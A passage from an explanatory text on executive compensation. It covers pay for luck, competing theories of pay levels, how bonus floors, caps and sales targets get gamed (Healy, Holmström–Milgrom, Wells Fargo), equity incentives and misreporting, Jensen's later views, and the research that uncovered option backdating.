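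For the 25 awards whose terms had ended, the median company's share price fell by 27.5 per cent, while the S&P 500 index rose by a median of 32.9 per cent over the same periods. The median payout was a quarter of the award's expected value, and five of the 16 chief executives received nothing. The company's share price beat the market for only 13 of all 40 awards.

This seems to count against the idea that a large enough incentive produces large results, but the study does not compare these companies with similar ones that made no such award. The awards were also designed to be hard to earn. A few executives, including those of Axon Enterprise and Regeneron, received more than three times the expected value, which raised the average payout to 82 per cent of that value. A shareholder who owns many such companies should care more about the average result than the median. The low payouts at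 least show that most of these executives did not get rich while their shareholders lost money.

### Paid for luck

In 2001, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan tested whether companies filter luck out of executives' pay, as Holmström's result suggests they should. They estimated how much of oil companies' performance came from changes in the oil price, then measured how pay responded to that part alone. Executives' pay rose about as much for a dollar the company gained through luck as for any other dollar. The same was true when the luck came from exchange rates or industry-wide performance.

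*As Luck Would Have It* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance), a later study of energy companies, found that a 10 per cent rise in oil prices still raises executive pay by 2 per cent, although the industry has changed a great deal since the period Bertrand and Mullainathan studied.

Much of this follows from paying people in ordinary stock, since an oil company's shares rise with the oil price whoever runs the company. Paul Oyer suggested in 2004 that this may suit the owners. When oil is expensive, rival companies can offer more for an experienced oil executive. Suppose he could earn $8 million elsewhere in a normal year and $12 million in a boom. His employer could renegotiate his contract every time the oil price moved, or give him stock that is likely to rise and fall in value with his outside offers.

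Removing luck from pay can also be expensive. An option indexed to rivals' shares pays only if the company beats them, so it is worth less and gives a weaker incentive than an ordinary option. Ingolf Dittmann, Ernst Maug and Oliver Spalt calculated that indexing all options while keeping incentives as strong would raise the cost of pay by 50 per cent on average. Private equity owners, who usually supervise managers closely, do not remove luck from pay any more than other owners do.

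But Oyer's explanation depends on executives having serious offers from elsewhere, and fewer than 3 per cent of new chief executives at S&P 500 companies come straight from the same job at another company. It also implies that pay should fall in bad times as readily as it rises in good ones. Bertrand and Mullainathan found some evidence that pay falls less readily, and Gerald Garvey and Todd Milbourn found more in 2006. Pay for luck was also stronger at companies without a large outside shareholder, which suggests that someone with a reason to object can reduce it. However, boards are more likely to dismiss chief executives after a bad year for the industry, so executives suffer from some bad luck.

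The 2025 US tariffs provide a recent example. Gerut (2026), in *CEOs got millions after boards ‘neutralized’ the impact of tariffs*, reports on a review of 22 large companies significantly exposed to them. Eight boards adjusted executives' pay to offset the cost. The drinkware company Yeti had operating income of $269.8 million, below the $283.2 million that executives needed to earn anything on their most important measure. The board added back $38 million for tariffs, which raised bonuses by 42.6 per cent. Ford told investors that tariffs had cost it $2 billion but did not exclude that cost when it calculated executives' pay.

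Under Holmström's principle, boards should exclude tariff costs when they calculate bonuses, at least the costs that executives could not have avoided. They should also exclude gains that come from luck. The Supreme Court struck the tariffs down in February 2026, and many companies have sued for refunds. If a board excluded the tariff costs from its bonus calculations but later counts the refund, it will be rewarding executives for good luck after protecting them from bad luck.

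### Do executives set their own pay?

The lawyers Lucian Bebchuk and Jesse Fried see paying for luck as part of a larger pattern. They argued in *Pay without Performance* (2004) that executives largely set their own pay, with the help of directors who want to stay on good terms with them. On this view, setting pay is itself an agency problem, as it would be if the shop owner from the earlier example let a committee of her manager's friends decide his pay. The main limit on pay is outrage. Directors fear embarrassment if shareholders and the public think pay is excessive, so they prefer forms of pay that are hard to see or easy to justify.

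This explains several otherwise puzzling practices. Until regulators required fuller disclosure in 2006, companies gave executives large pensions and perks that shareholders could not easily value. David Yermack found that when companies first revealed that their chief executive used the company plane for private trips, their shares fell by an average of 1.1 per cent. The flights cost an average of only $65,200 a year, so investors probably took them as a sign of wider trouble. Executives also receive bonuses simply for completing acquisitions. Chase Manhattan paid William Harrison $20 million for negotiating its purchase of J.P. Morgan in 2000. The negotiations took three weeks, and Chase's share price then fell by a third.

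Between 1985 and 1997, American states passed laws at different times that made hostile takeovers harder. These laws, which individual companies did not choose, reduced one threat to the managers of badly run companies. Bertrand and Mullainathan compared companies incorporated in those states with companies elsewhere, before and after each law. The chief executive's pay rose by about 5 per cent in companies without a large outside shareholder. In companies with one, pay hardly rose but became more sensitive to profits. It seems that executives took more pay when they had less to fear from a takeover, unless a large shareholder was watching them.

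Bebchuk and Fried's account does not easily explain the long-run rise in pay. Executive pay at large American companies rose sixfold between 1980 and 2014, but boards became more independent and shareholders more powerful over much the same period. If executives' power over boards were the main cause, pay should have fallen. In 2003, new stock exchange rules required a majority of the board and every member of the committee that sets pay to be independent. One study found that this reduced pay, but another showed that the reduction came almost entirely from two unusual companies, and that without them, independent pay committees were associated with higher pay. A possible reply from Thomas Piketty and Emmanuel Saez is that people used to find very high pay shocking and no longer do.

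### Or does the market set it?

The main alternative is that companies compete for talented executives and pay what they must. Xavier Gabaix and Augustin Landier put this into a simple model in 2008. Suppose one candidate would make a company 0.1 per cent more valuable than the next best candidate would. This is worth $10 million to a company worth $10 billion and $60 million to one worth $60 billion, so the largest companies outbid the others for the best people. With the figures they thought realistic, the pay at a company of size *S* is

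*w* = *D* × *S*\*^(2/3) × *S*^(1/3),

where *S*\* is the size of a typical large company and *D* is a constant. A company eight times as large as another pays twice as much. But if every company becomes six times as large, pay rises sixfold, because each company's rivals can also afford to offer more. Large companies did become about six times as valuable between 1980 and 2011, and pay kept pace.

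The model does much worse for earlier decades. Companies also grew between the 1940s and the early 1970s, but the median chief executive's pay barely changed. Gabaix and Landier suggest that companies then promoted from within, so they were not yet bidding against each other. Most still promote from within, however, and chief executives rarely move directly between companies. Share prices also tend to rise when an old, long-serving chief executive dies, which is hard to reconcile with a market that puts the right person in each job. Competition for talent also doesn't explain why companies hid pay from their own shareholders.

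New evidence from Denmark supports the claim that talent matters. Hummels, Munch and Zhang (2026), in *Using Global Shocks to Understand the Level and Structure of Executive Compensation*, studied how changes in foreign trade that companies did not cause affected them and their chief executives. Favourable changes made companies larger and more valuable and raised pay. More able chief executives lost less from unfavourable changes and gained more from favourable ones, and the value they added was more than 100 times their pay. This also complicates the argument about luck, because an executive who uses a lucky event better than others would has earned part of the gain. However, an executive who is worth far more than his pay can still have a badly designed contract.

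Competition seems to better explain the general level of pay since 1980, while managers' power seems to better explain its hidden and one-sided parts. Edmans and colleagues conclude that no single view can explain all the evidence. They also think critics worry too much about the level of pay. In 2014 the median chief executive of an S&P 500 company received $10.1 million, about 0.03 per cent of the median company's value, and bad incentives can easily cost shareholders many times that amount.

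### Does the theory make managers selfish?

Both accounts assume that executives pursue their own interests. Sumantra Ghoshal, a professor at London Business School, argued in a 2005 article that business schools had helped to make this true, because managers can learn to behave as a theory says they do. If a company treats its managers as people who will cheat unless someone watches and pays them, they have less reason to be loyal. Some will start to cheat, and the company will conclude that it needs more supervision and stronger incentives. Ghoshal thought business schools had freed their students from a sense of moral responsibility by teaching agency theory as fact.

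Some experiments with students seem to support him. In 1993, Robert Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan had students play a game for money in which each player earned more by betraying the other, but both earned more if they cooperated than if they betrayed each other. Economics students betrayed their partners about 60 per cent of the time and other students about 39 per cent. But selfish people may be more likely to choose economics. Bruno Frey and Stephan Meier checked this at the University of Zurich, where students decide every term whether to give to two funds for needy students. They found that studying economics did not make students less generous, but that less generous students were more likely to choose it.

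Evidence about actual managers gives Ghoshal more support. Daron Acemoglu, Alex He and Daniel le Maire studied companies in the United States and Denmark that appointed a chief executive with a business degree. Within five years, wages were 6 per cent lower in the United States and 3 per cent lower in Denmark than they would otherwise have been, while sales and investment grew no faster. When exports rose, only managers without business degrees shared the resulting profits with their workers. In Denmark, the researchers also used the influence of role models on students' choice of degree to separate the effect of the education from the kind of person who chooses it, and the effect remained.

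Ghoshal alleged something slightly different, that agency theory taught managers to cheat the people they work for. A manager who holds down wages may be serving shareholders faithfully, and the study does not separate the effect of agency theory from that of everything else business schools teach. Managers also cheated shareholders long before anyone taught the theory, as Berle and Means described in 1932. Ghoshal's claim that managers can learn different values from their education is plausible, but there is little direct evidence that agency theory taught them to cheat.

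## How are bonus plans gamed?

Employees find out what their employer rewards and do more of it, even when the employer wants something else. Steven Kerr, a management scholar, collected cases of this in his 1975 article *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B*. A journal for executives reissued it as a classic twenty years later (Kerr, 1995), and writers on AI have since cited it too.

One of his cases is an insurance company that wanted its clerks to pay surgical claims accurately. It judged their accuracy by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint from policyholders. People who received too little complained, but people who received too much usually kept quiet. New clerks soon learned the rule "When in doubt, pay it out!" If a clerk could not tell which of two operations a surgeon had performed, writing to ask would delay the payment, and the company also tracked how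 many claims its clerks paid within two days.

Kerr also compares American soldiers in two wars. In the Second World War they went home when the war was won, so they had a personal reason to help win it. A soldier in Vietnam went home when his tour of duty ended, whatever the state of the war, so he did best by staying out of danger until then. Kerr thought this helped explain why soldiers in Vietnam more often avoided combat or disobeyed orders. The comparison is weak evidence because the wars differed in many other ways, including how many soldiers believed in them. The insurance case is more convincing because the clerks' rule follows directly from what the company counted.

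### A floor and a cap

The insurance company counted the wrong thing, but even a bonus that depends on profit, which shareholders do want, can distort behaviour if the formula has a floor or a cap. Healy (1984), in *The Effect of Bonus Schemes on Accounting Decisions*, studied plans of this kind, which nearly all large American manufacturers used by 1980. Standard Oil of California, for example, set aside for bonuses 2 per cent of any income above 6 per cent of its capital. Some companies also capped the total. Gulf Oil's bonus fund could receive at most a tenth of what the company paid in dividends.

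Suppose a manager receives 2 per cent of profit above a floor of $100 million, and nothing more once profit passes a cap of $150 million. If reported profit in millions is *E*, his bonus in millions is

0.02 × min{50, max{*E* − 100, 0}}.

The manager has some control over *E*, because profit differs from cash flow. A company that delivers goods in December counts the profit in December, even if the customer pays in February. Accountants use the term "accruals" for the difference between profit and cash flow. Some accruals depend on the manager's judgement of, for example, how fast machines will wear out or how many customers will fail to pay. He can also hurry a delivery or hold it back until January. These choices mostly move profit from one year to another, so if he adds $20 million this year, he will have $20 million less to report later.

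In the table's example, he can move up to $20 million of profit between this year and next, and next year's profit will be $125 million before any shift.

| This year's profit before any shift | Profit he reports this year | Profit he reports next year | Bonuses over two years | Bonuses without the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $70 million | $50 million | $145 million | $900,000 | $500,000 |
| $120 million | $140 million | $105 million | $900,000 | $900,000 |
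| $170 million | $150 million | $145 million | $1,900,000 | $1,500,000 |

At $70 million he cannot reach the floor, so he makes a bad year look worse and saves the profit for next year. Accountants call this "taking a bath". At $170 million he is already past the cap, so he again saves what profit he can for next year. At $120 million he pulls profit forward from next year. This does not increase the total, but he gets $400,000 one year sooner and no longer risks losing it to a bad year.

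A manager whose profit is just below the floor may gain by shifting profit into this year or into the next, depending on what he expects next year. With a profit of $90 million, he could report $110 million and collect $200,000, but next year's bonus would then fall to $100,000. He would earn more by reporting $70 million now and collecting $900,000 next year. However, if he expected a profit of only $80 million next year, deferring profit would only raise next year's figure to the floor and earn him no bonus, so he would take the $200,000 now.

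Healy collected the terms of companies' bonus plans from proxy statements. Earlier researchers had assumed that a bonus always makes managers want higher profits, and their results conflicted. Healy had usable data for 94 of the 250 largest American industrial companies, covering 1,527 company-years between 1930 and 1980. The bonus plan had a cap in 447 of those company-years. He grouped the company-years by whether profits were below the plan's floor, above its cap or in between, and compared the groups' accruals.

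Accruals were lower on average below the floor and past the cap than in between, as he had predicted. Inventories, which managers can adjust fairly easily, fell in 41 per cent of company-years below the floor and 31 per cent past the cap, but in only 20 per cent of those in between. The results for plans without a cap were weaker. Accruals averaged −3.7 per cent of assets below the floor and −1.6 per cent above it, but they were negative about equally often in both groups.

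Healy pointed out that these comparisons are flawed because accruals can vary without any manipulation. A company that has to write off a failed factory will have negative accruals and is also more likely to end up below the floor. An unexpected surge in demand empties the warehouses and brings in cash, so a company past the cap may have low accruals. He therefore compared companies past their cap with uncapped companies that had similar cash flows. The companies past their cap had lower accruals at nine of the ten levels of cash flow he examined. Ten tosses of a fair coin would produce at least nine heads only about once in 93 tries. Companies that had a cap but had not reached it had higher accruals than uncapped companies, again in nine cases out of ten.

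Later studies disagreed about what managers do when profit is below the floor. In 1995 Robert Holthausen, David Larcker and Richard Sloan confirmed that managers hold profit back once they reach the maximum bonus, but found no sign that they do so below the floor. Jennifer Gaver, Kenneth Gaver and Jeffrey Austin found that managers raise profit in those bad years, the opposite of Healy's result. Flora Guidry, Andrew Leone and Steve Rock then studied business units within a single conglomerate, whose managers had less reason to think about the share price, and their results supported Healy. Managers seem to adjust profits to suit their bonuses, but what they do in a bad year probably also depends on other pressures, such as those from lenders and investors.

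### Work that nobody measures

Moving profit from December to January often costs shareholders little. It matters more if a manager puts less effort into something valuable because his pay depends on something else. Holmström and Milgrom analysed this problem in a 1991 paper, where they also explained how pay both rewards work and shares out risk.

Paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores is one example. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and clear speech, which the tests did not cover. In 1989 a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, gave her geography classes the answers to a state test of basic skills to improve her rating.

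The same thing can happen in a bank. Suppose a banker opens one account for every hour he spends selling, and spends the rest of his time helping customers with problems. The bank can count the accounts but not the help. An hour of selling is worth $30 to the bank, and an hour of help is worth $50, because satisfied customers stay. On a flat wage he works 40 hours and divides them equally between selling and helping, as the bank asks. Each dollar of commission per account makes him spend four more hours selling and three fewer helping.

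| Commission per account | Hours selling | Hours helping | Value to the bank before his pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 20 | $1,600 |
| $2 | 28 | 14 | $1,540 |
| $4 | 36 | 8 | $1,480 |

The bank loses money with every increase in the commission, even before counting the commission itself. But a head office that looked only at the number of accounts would see it rise from 20 to 36 a week and conclude that the commission was working.

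In the earlier model with a single task, the best share was *b* = 1/(1 + *rc*σ²). With a second task that the owner cannot measure, Holmström and Milgrom's result becomes

*b* = (*B*₁ − *kB*₂)/(1 + *rc*σ²).

Here *B*₁ and *B*₂ are what another unit of measured and unmeasured effort is worth to the owner, and *k* is how much unmeasured effort she loses for each unit of measured effort she gains. In the bank, *k* is ¾, so the top of the fraction is 30 − ¾ × 50 = −7.5. Taken literally, this means the bank should charge the banker for every account he opens. But he could then open fewer, so in practice the best the bank can do is pay a flat wage. Measuring the accounts more accurately would not help, because the top of the fraction would be negative even if σ² were zero.

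A flat wage works here only because the banker does a reasonable amount of work without a commission. Most earlier models assumed that people do nothing unless somebody pays them for it. Holmström and Milgrom instead assumed that people enjoy work up to a point and, within that limit, don't mind which task they do. If the banker did nothing on a flat wage, the bank might have to pay a commission to get any work at all, even if it led the banker to neglect customers.

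The model helps explain why so few contracts contain strong incentives. Commercial builders often earn more for finishing on time, but kitchen remodelling contracts rarely offer this, although delays are common and unpleasant. Holmström and Milgrom suggest that a commercial buyer can specify and check the quality of standard work, whereas a homeowner who paid for speed might get a careless job. Another possible reason they mention is that homeowners keep changing the design, which would undo any deadline.

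An employer can also give the tasks that are easy to measure to one employee and the rest to another, then pay the first by results and the second a flat wage, without either neglecting anything. Sometimes an employer can use ownership instead of measurement. Fast-food franchisees keep at least 90 per cent of their sales, while managers of restaurants that the same chain owns typically have no explicit incentive pay. Franchisees also own the restaurant's future profits, so they have a reason not to ruin the business to raise this year's sales.

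### Two million accounts at Wells Fargo

Wells Fargo, one of the largest American banks, wanted each customer to use several of its products, and it regularly told investors how many the average household had. It set sales goals for branch employees and paid bonuses for selling more. According to a September 2016 consent order from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, employees met these goals by opening accounts customers had not requested. They moved money from customers' existing accounts into the new ones so that the new accounts would count as funded. They also ordered debit cards without permission and invented email addresses to enrol people in online banking.

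The bank's own analysis, which the order cites, identified 1,534,280 deposit accounts and 565,443 credit card applications that customers may not have authorized. Only about 99,000 of the accounts produced fees, totaling about $2.4 million, or little more than a dollar for each of the 2.1 million accounts and applications. The bank paid $185 million in penalties to the Bureau, another federal regulator and the city and county of Los Angeles. By then it had dismissed roughly 5,300 employees over these practices.

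These employees produced the measured result without doing the work it was supposed to represent, which goes further than neglecting a task the bank could not measure. Like any all-or-nothing target, the goals made this tempting, because one more account might save an employee's bonus or even his job.

Wells Fargo could have found out much earlier by asking a sample of customers whether they wanted their accounts. In February 2020 it agreed to pay $3 billion to settle federal investigations, and it accepted a statement of facts showing that senior managers of its branch business had known of the practices as early as 2002. They had a reason not to look too closely, because the sales figures made them look successful too. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, found that the bank had misled investors by publicizing sales figures that included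 accounts customers did not need or use. The bank abolished product sales goals for its branch employees in October 2016, which moved their pay closer to Holmström and Milgrom's flat wage.

### Do shares lead executives to misreport profits?

Executives who own shares or options have another reason to inflate profits, because investors pay more for a company that seems profitable. In 2002 the SEC sued the copier company Xerox for manipulating its accounts, and Xerox had to lower its reported revenue for 1997 to 2001 by $2.1 billion and its net income by $1.4 billion. While the profits were inflated, the chief executive exercised options worth more than $20 million, almost three times as much as in the previous five years.

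Bergstresser and Philippon (2006), in *CEO incentives and earnings management*, tested whether this was part of a wider pattern, using data on American companies from 1994 to 2000. They calculated how much a chief executive would gain if the share price rose by 1 per cent, then divided this by the sum of that gain, salary and bonus. An executive who would gain $250,000 and earned $750,000 in salary and bonus would have a ratio of 25 per cent. Among companies with assets below $1 billion, a quarter had ratios under about 8 per cent and a quarter had ratios over about 35 per cent. A ratio of 35 per cent rather than 8 per cent was associated with accruals that were larger, in either direction, by about 2 per cent of the company's assets. The average size of accruals at these companies was about 9 per cent of assets. At larger companies the estimated effect was about a fifth as strong.

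Chief executives also exercised more options in years when accruals were unusually high. At a company worth $5 billion, the extra amount came to about $1.1 million. Natasha Burns and Simi Kedia studied restatements, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published. They found in 2006 that restatements were more common where the chief executive's options gained more from a rising share price. They found no such link for shares, salary or bonuses.

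Armstrong, Jagolinzer and Larcker (2010), in *Chief Executive Officer Equity Incentives and Accounting Irregularities*, counted at least ten recent studies of whether equity incentives are linked to misreporting. Eight had found some link, but their findings differed on which kinds of stock or options mattered, even when they used much the same companies and years. Most of the studies matched companies that had misreported with others of similar size in the same industry, then used a regression to adjust for other differences.

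But companies that give executives a lot of stock differ from others in ways that also affect their accounts. A fast-growing company, for example, often pays in options, and its accruals rise because customers owe it more and more money. Bergstresser and Philippon adjusted for several signs of growth but admitted that they could not measure a company's prospects directly. A regression also depends on an assumed shape for each relationship, and a wrong assumption can produce a link that isn't there.

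Armstrong and colleagues paired chief executives whose companies and circumstances were similar but who had different amounts at stake in the share price. In 4,559 pairs from 2001 to 2005, they compared restatements, shareholder lawsuits over accounting and SEC enforcement actions. Executives with more at stake had no more of these problems than their counterparts, and by some measures slightly fewer.

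Three years later, two of the same researchers and two new colleagues offered an explanation for the disagreement in *The Relation Between Equity Incentives and Misreporting* (Armstrong, Larcker and colleagues, 2013). They applied both methods to the same measures of misreporting. The regressions showed that executives who gained more from a rising share price misreported more, but the matched pairs did not, so the choice of method accounted for much of the conflict. Both methods, however, showed more misreporting among executives who gained more from a *volatile* share price.

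This makes sense because false accounts are a gamble. If the SEC takes action against a company for its accounts, the company loses 38 per cent of its value on average. Like the executive whose options were about to expire, someone whose strike price is close to the share price can gain from a gamble that costs shareholders money. Someone whose strike price is far below the share price may not. Suppose the share price is $50, and false accounts are equally likely to raise it to $60 or, if discovered, lower it to $30. The gamble would lower the average value of an option with a $10 strike price from $40 to $35, so its holder would lose as much as a shareholder and have no more reason to cheat.

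Executives with many options often gain more from both a higher share price and a more volatile one. When Armstrong and colleagues considered both effects together, only the gain from volatility predicted misreporting. This was also true when they followed individual companies over time, so a lasting difference between companies is less likely to explain the result. It also fits Burns and Kedia's finding that misreporting was linked to options but not to shares. A weakness of all these studies is that researchers can't observe misreporting that never comes to light. Unusual accruals may have innocent explanations, and restatements and lawsuits reveal only the misreporting that executives failed to hide.

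### Jensen's later views

Michael Jensen had done more than almost anyone to persuade boards to tie pay to results, but in the 2000s he criticized how companies had done it. His *Paying People to Lie* (2003) deals with bonuses tied to annual budgets. If head office asks a division's manager how much profit he can make next year, and then pays him a bonus for reaching that figure, he will name one he can easily reach. Head office expects this and demands more, so they haggle, and the company plans its year around numbers that neither believes. An ordinary budget bonus thus rewards managers for misstating what they know, which Groves's scheme for a conglomerate gave them no reason to do.

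Managers also waste money to reach a target once they have agreed to it. Jensen described a maker of heavy equipment whose English plant shipped unfinished machines to a warehouse in the Netherlands to record the sales before the quarter ended. The managers got their bonuses, but the high cost of finishing the machines there reduced the company's profit.

Jensen proposed that managers' bonuses rise in a straight line with what they achieve, regardless of the budget target. The manager with a floor of $100 million and a cap of $150 million would instead get 2 per cent of every dollar of profit, with a lower salary to compensate. If he moved $20 million of profit into next year, he would lose $400,000 this year and gain $400,000 next year, so he would have little reason to do it. He would also lose money by shipping unfinished machines abroad, since that lowers total profit. However, the terms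 have to stay fixed, because if head office makes them harder after each good year, managers will again have a reason to hold back.

Few companies seem to have taken this advice. Bonham (2019) observes in *Recognition Rules and Compensation* that floors and caps are still common in executives' bonuses, even though research suggests that they distort behaviour. However, a straight-line bonus exposes the manager to losses in bad years, so he will want higher pay in return. It also cannot make up for a bad measure, since a banker who earned $5 for every account would gain as much from a false one as from a real one.

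An executive's shares already pay along a straight line, but in *Agency Costs of Overvalued Equity* (2005), Jensen argued that they too can do harm when the price is far above the company's true value. By definition, the company's managers cannot produce the results that investors expect, except by luck. Admitting this would lower the price and might lose them their jobs, so they may instead adjust the accounts, then make risky acquisitions and finally commit fraud. Jensen guessed that the energy company Enron was worth about $30 billion when its shares were valued at nearly $70 billion. He thought its managers destroyed a good business by trying to defend the higher valuation.

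A takeover cannot solve the problem of overvalued shares as it might solve the problem of a lazy manager, because nobody can profit by buying a company for more than it is worth. Giving executives more stock makes the problem worse, and Jensen compared it to "throwing gasoline on a fire". This was a large change of emphasis from 1990, when he and Murphy had wanted chief executives' pay to depend more on the share price. He still believed that incentives work, but he worried that they now rewarded executives for keeping up a share price that was too high.

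Jensen looked mainly to boards for a remedy. He argued that directors should watch for signs that the shares are overpriced, and that executives should refuse to promise growth they cannot deliver, even if the share price falls as a result. This would be difficult, because directors would have to judge the company's value better than the market does. It would also divide shareholders, since an inflated price benefits those who plan to sell soon at the expense of those who stay or buy later. In a 2004 paper with Murphy and Eric Wruck, Jensen also recommended that companies limit how soon executives can sell their shares and recover pay later found to be based on false figures. An executive who has to keep her shares for years gains much less from today's inflated price, but she could still gain from a false date on the option grant.

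## What was option backdating, and how was it found?

Backdating means putting a false, earlier date on an option grant, which is valuable because the date normally determines the strike price. Suppose a company grants its chief executive 100,000 options on 31 March, when its shares trade at $50, but dates the grant 10 March because the shares closed at $40 that day. The strike price is then $40 instead of $50, so the executive starts $1 million ahead (100,000 × $10), while the paperwork shows an ordinary grant at the market price. He usually has to wait a year or more to exercise the options, but if the share price is still $50 by then, he makes $1 million, whereas honestly dated options would have made him nothing.

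The board could have given the executive more options, or a lower strike price without the false date. Lie (2004), in *On the timing of CEO stock option awards*, reports several reasons the pay consultant Paul Dorf gave for not doing so. Option plans limited how many options a company could grant, and shareholders disliked both large grants and options "at a discount". A discount also counted as an expense in the accounts.

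### What was unlawful

A company could lawfully have given its chief executive the same $1 million by granting the options on 31 March with a strike price of $40, as long as its plan allowed this and it told shareholders, recorded the discount as an expense and paid the right tax. The false record was unlawful, and so were the accounts and tax returns based on it. The company overstated its profit by leaving $1 million of pay out of its accounts, and it misled shareholders about the terms of the grant. It might also claim a tax deduction it was not entitled to. Lie (2006) told the US Senate in *Testimony of Erik Lie* that anyone who forged documents to backdate options might also have committed a federal offence.

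In *Stock Options*, a report for Congress, Bickley and Shorter (2008) correctly write that backdating is "not necessarily illegal". This was little help to the companies involved, because companies had little reason to backdate unless they kept it secret. An open discount would have brought back the expense and the shareholders' objections. When readers kept making the point about legality, a writer in Fortune (2007) challenged them to name one company that had ever backdated its options openly. Carelessness was a better excuse, and Bickley and Shorter mention companies that backdated grants to recent recruits without understanding the accounting and tax rules. Some employees did not know that their options carried a false date.

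### Prices that fell before grants and rose after them

Outsiders could not see when a board had actually decided to grant options. Before August 2002, a company might not disclose a January grant until more than a year later. But researchers could compare the official grant dates with share prices.

Yermack (1997), in *Good Timing*, studied 620 stock option awards to chief executives of Fortune 500 companies between 1992 and 1994. In the 50 trading days after an award, the company's shares beat the market by more than 2 per cent on average, although their returns had been normal beforehand. The awards also tended to come shortly before favourable company news. Yermack inferred that chief executives knew when good news was coming and got their options before it was released.

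Lie, a finance professor at the University of Iowa, examined 5,977 awards from 1992 to 2002. He concentrated on 1,668 that did not fall near the anniversary of the previous year's award, because executives have more influence over irregular dates. On average, the shares did 3 per cent worse than expected in the 30 trading days before these awards. They did 2 per cent better than expected in the next ten days and almost another 2 per cent better in the twenty after that. The pattern grew stronger over the decade. Foresight could explain it only if executives had become remarkably good at predicting when their share price would turn.

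A simpler explanation was that the grant dates were chosen in hindsight. Suppose a company's shares close at $50, $46, $40, $45 and $50 in five successive weeks. Someone who looks back and picks the date with the lowest price, $40, will find that the shares fell before it and rose after it.

Lie used movements in the whole stock market to distinguish hindsight from foresight. An executive may know that his company is about to announce good results, but he is unlikely to know whether the whole market will rise this week. Lie used a standard model to separate the part of each share's return that followed the market from the part specific to the company. If a typical share falls by 5 per cent while the market falls by 2 per cent, the market accounts for 2 points of the fall and the company for 3. For each award, he also chose five random dates for the same company as a comparison.

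The market-wide part of stock returns was unusually low just before the awards and unusually high just after them. A board that waited for the market to fall would not produce this pattern, because the market would be no more likely than usual to rise afterwards. So unless executives could forecast the market over a few days, someone had chosen at least some of the dates in retrospect. Lie acknowledged evidence that insiders can predict the market over longer periods, but knew of none that they can do so over days or weeks. He also warned that his method might be useless for identifying individual companies that backdated.

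The SEC had already found at least one case of backdating. In 2003 it charged Peregrine Systems with fraud for dating options to the day of the quarter when its share price was lowest, which had hidden about $90 million of expenses. Christopher Cox, then the SEC's chairman, described the case at a Senate Banking Committee hearing, published as *Stock Options Backdating* (2009). He said the SEC had also worked with Lie and other academics to find signs of backdating in market data.

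### The two-day rule

A change in the law made a better test possible. From 29 August 2002, executives had to report a grant to the SEC within two business days. A company that obeyed could no longer pick a date from the past few months when the price was low, but it could still grant options shortly before good news. If foresight explained the earlier pattern, the rule should have had little effect on it.

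*Does backdating explain the stock price pattern around executive stock option grants?* (Heron and Lie, 2006) compared grants before and after the change at companies in the same database. The table shows how much better or worse the shares did than expected, on average.

| Date of grant | Number of grants | 30 trading days up to the grant | First day after | 30 trading days after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
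| January 2000 to 28 August 2002 | 1,647 | −5.6% | +1.3% | +3.7% |
| 29 August 2002 to November 2004 | 1,578 | −1.0% | +0.3% | +1.0% |

Most of the pattern disappeared, though the scandals at Enron and other companies might also have made executives more careful. But Heron and Lie also found large differences among grants made under the new rule, about a fifth of which were reported after the deadline. When executives reported a grant within one day, the share price showed no unusual movement before or after it. When they reported it after two or three days, a small pattern appeared close to the grant date. The pattern was strongest with longer delays and stretched over several weeks. An executive's foresight should not depend on how late he files a form, so these differences are strong evidence that backdating caused most of the pattern.

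### How common was it?

Heron and Lie (2009), in *What Fraction of Stock Option Grants to Top Executives Have Been Backdated*, made an estimate from 39,888 grants at 7,774 companies between 1996 and 2005. For each grant, they took the return on the shares in the 20 trading days after it and subtracted the return in the 20 trading days before it. If the dates were honest, the result should be negative about half the time. Suppose that a fraction *p* of the grants have manipulated dates, and that the result is always positive for these. The fraction of negative results is then

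*q* = ½(1 − *p*), so *p* = 1 − 2*q*.

The result was negative for about 43.2 per cent of the grants, which implies that 13.6 per cent had manipulated dates.

This method also counts grants that executives timed by foresight, but its estimate is only 0.3 per cent for grants reported within a day, so foresight probably adds little to the overall estimate. The true figure may even be higher. When Heron and Lie replaced the grant dates with random ones, the result was positive only 48 per cent of the time. If the same were true of honest grants, about 17 per cent of all grants would have had manipulated dates.

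Manipulation was more common among grants at the market price that did not follow a yearly schedule, as the following estimates show.

| Unscheduled grants at the market price | Estimated share manipulated |
|---|---|
| All, before 29 August 2002 | 23.0% |
| Technology companies, before | 32.0% |
| Other companies, before | 20.1% |
| Companies with the steadiest share prices, before | 13.6% |
| Companies with the most volatile share prices, before | 29.0% |
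| Reported on time, after | 7.0% |
| Reported late, after | 19.9% |

Backdating is most profitable when the share price swings widely, so one would expect the difference between steady and volatile companies. The two-day rule did not end the practice, partly because executives who ignored the deadline seem to have kept backdating almost as before.

Heron and Lie estimated that 29.2 per cent of the companies, or about 2,270, had manipulated at least one grant to a top executive. The authorities examined only a small fraction of that number. According to Bickley and Shorter, the SEC was investigating 160 companies at the peak.

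### One in 300 billion

On 18 March 2006, Charles Forelle and James Bandler of the *Wall Street Journal* published the odds that individual executives had received such well-timed grants by luck. The Pulitzer Prizes' *The Wall Street Journal* (2007) includes their article in its collection of prize-winning work.

Jeffrey Rich, the former chief executive of Affiliated Computer Services, received six option grants between 1995 and 2002, all dated just before the share price rose. The shares fell 28 per cent in the 20 trading days before one of them, in October 1998, and rose 60 per cent in the next 20. The *Journal* put the odds of the whole series occurring by chance at about one in 300 billion. Rich called it "blind luck" and denied any backdating. A company spokeswoman said that the board had granted options when the share price dipped, which would explain the falls before the grants but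 not the repeated rises after them.

Such odds can mislead, because anyone who checks enough people will find some who were merely lucky. But even if the reporters had checked 10,000 executives, the chance of finding a series as unlikely as Rich's by luck would have been only about one in 30 million.

By late December, at least 130 American companies were under investigation. In another article that month, the *Journal* wrote that advocates had once seen options as an incentive that "aligned executives' interests with those of shareholders".

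### Three companies, three outcomes

The *Journal*'s article also covered William McGuire, head of the health insurer UnitedHealth. His employment agreement let him choose the dates of his own grants by telling the chairman of the pay committee. One grant, equal to 14.6 million options after later share splits, was dated in October 1999, on the day of the year's lowest share price. A committee member denied that anyone had backdated it.

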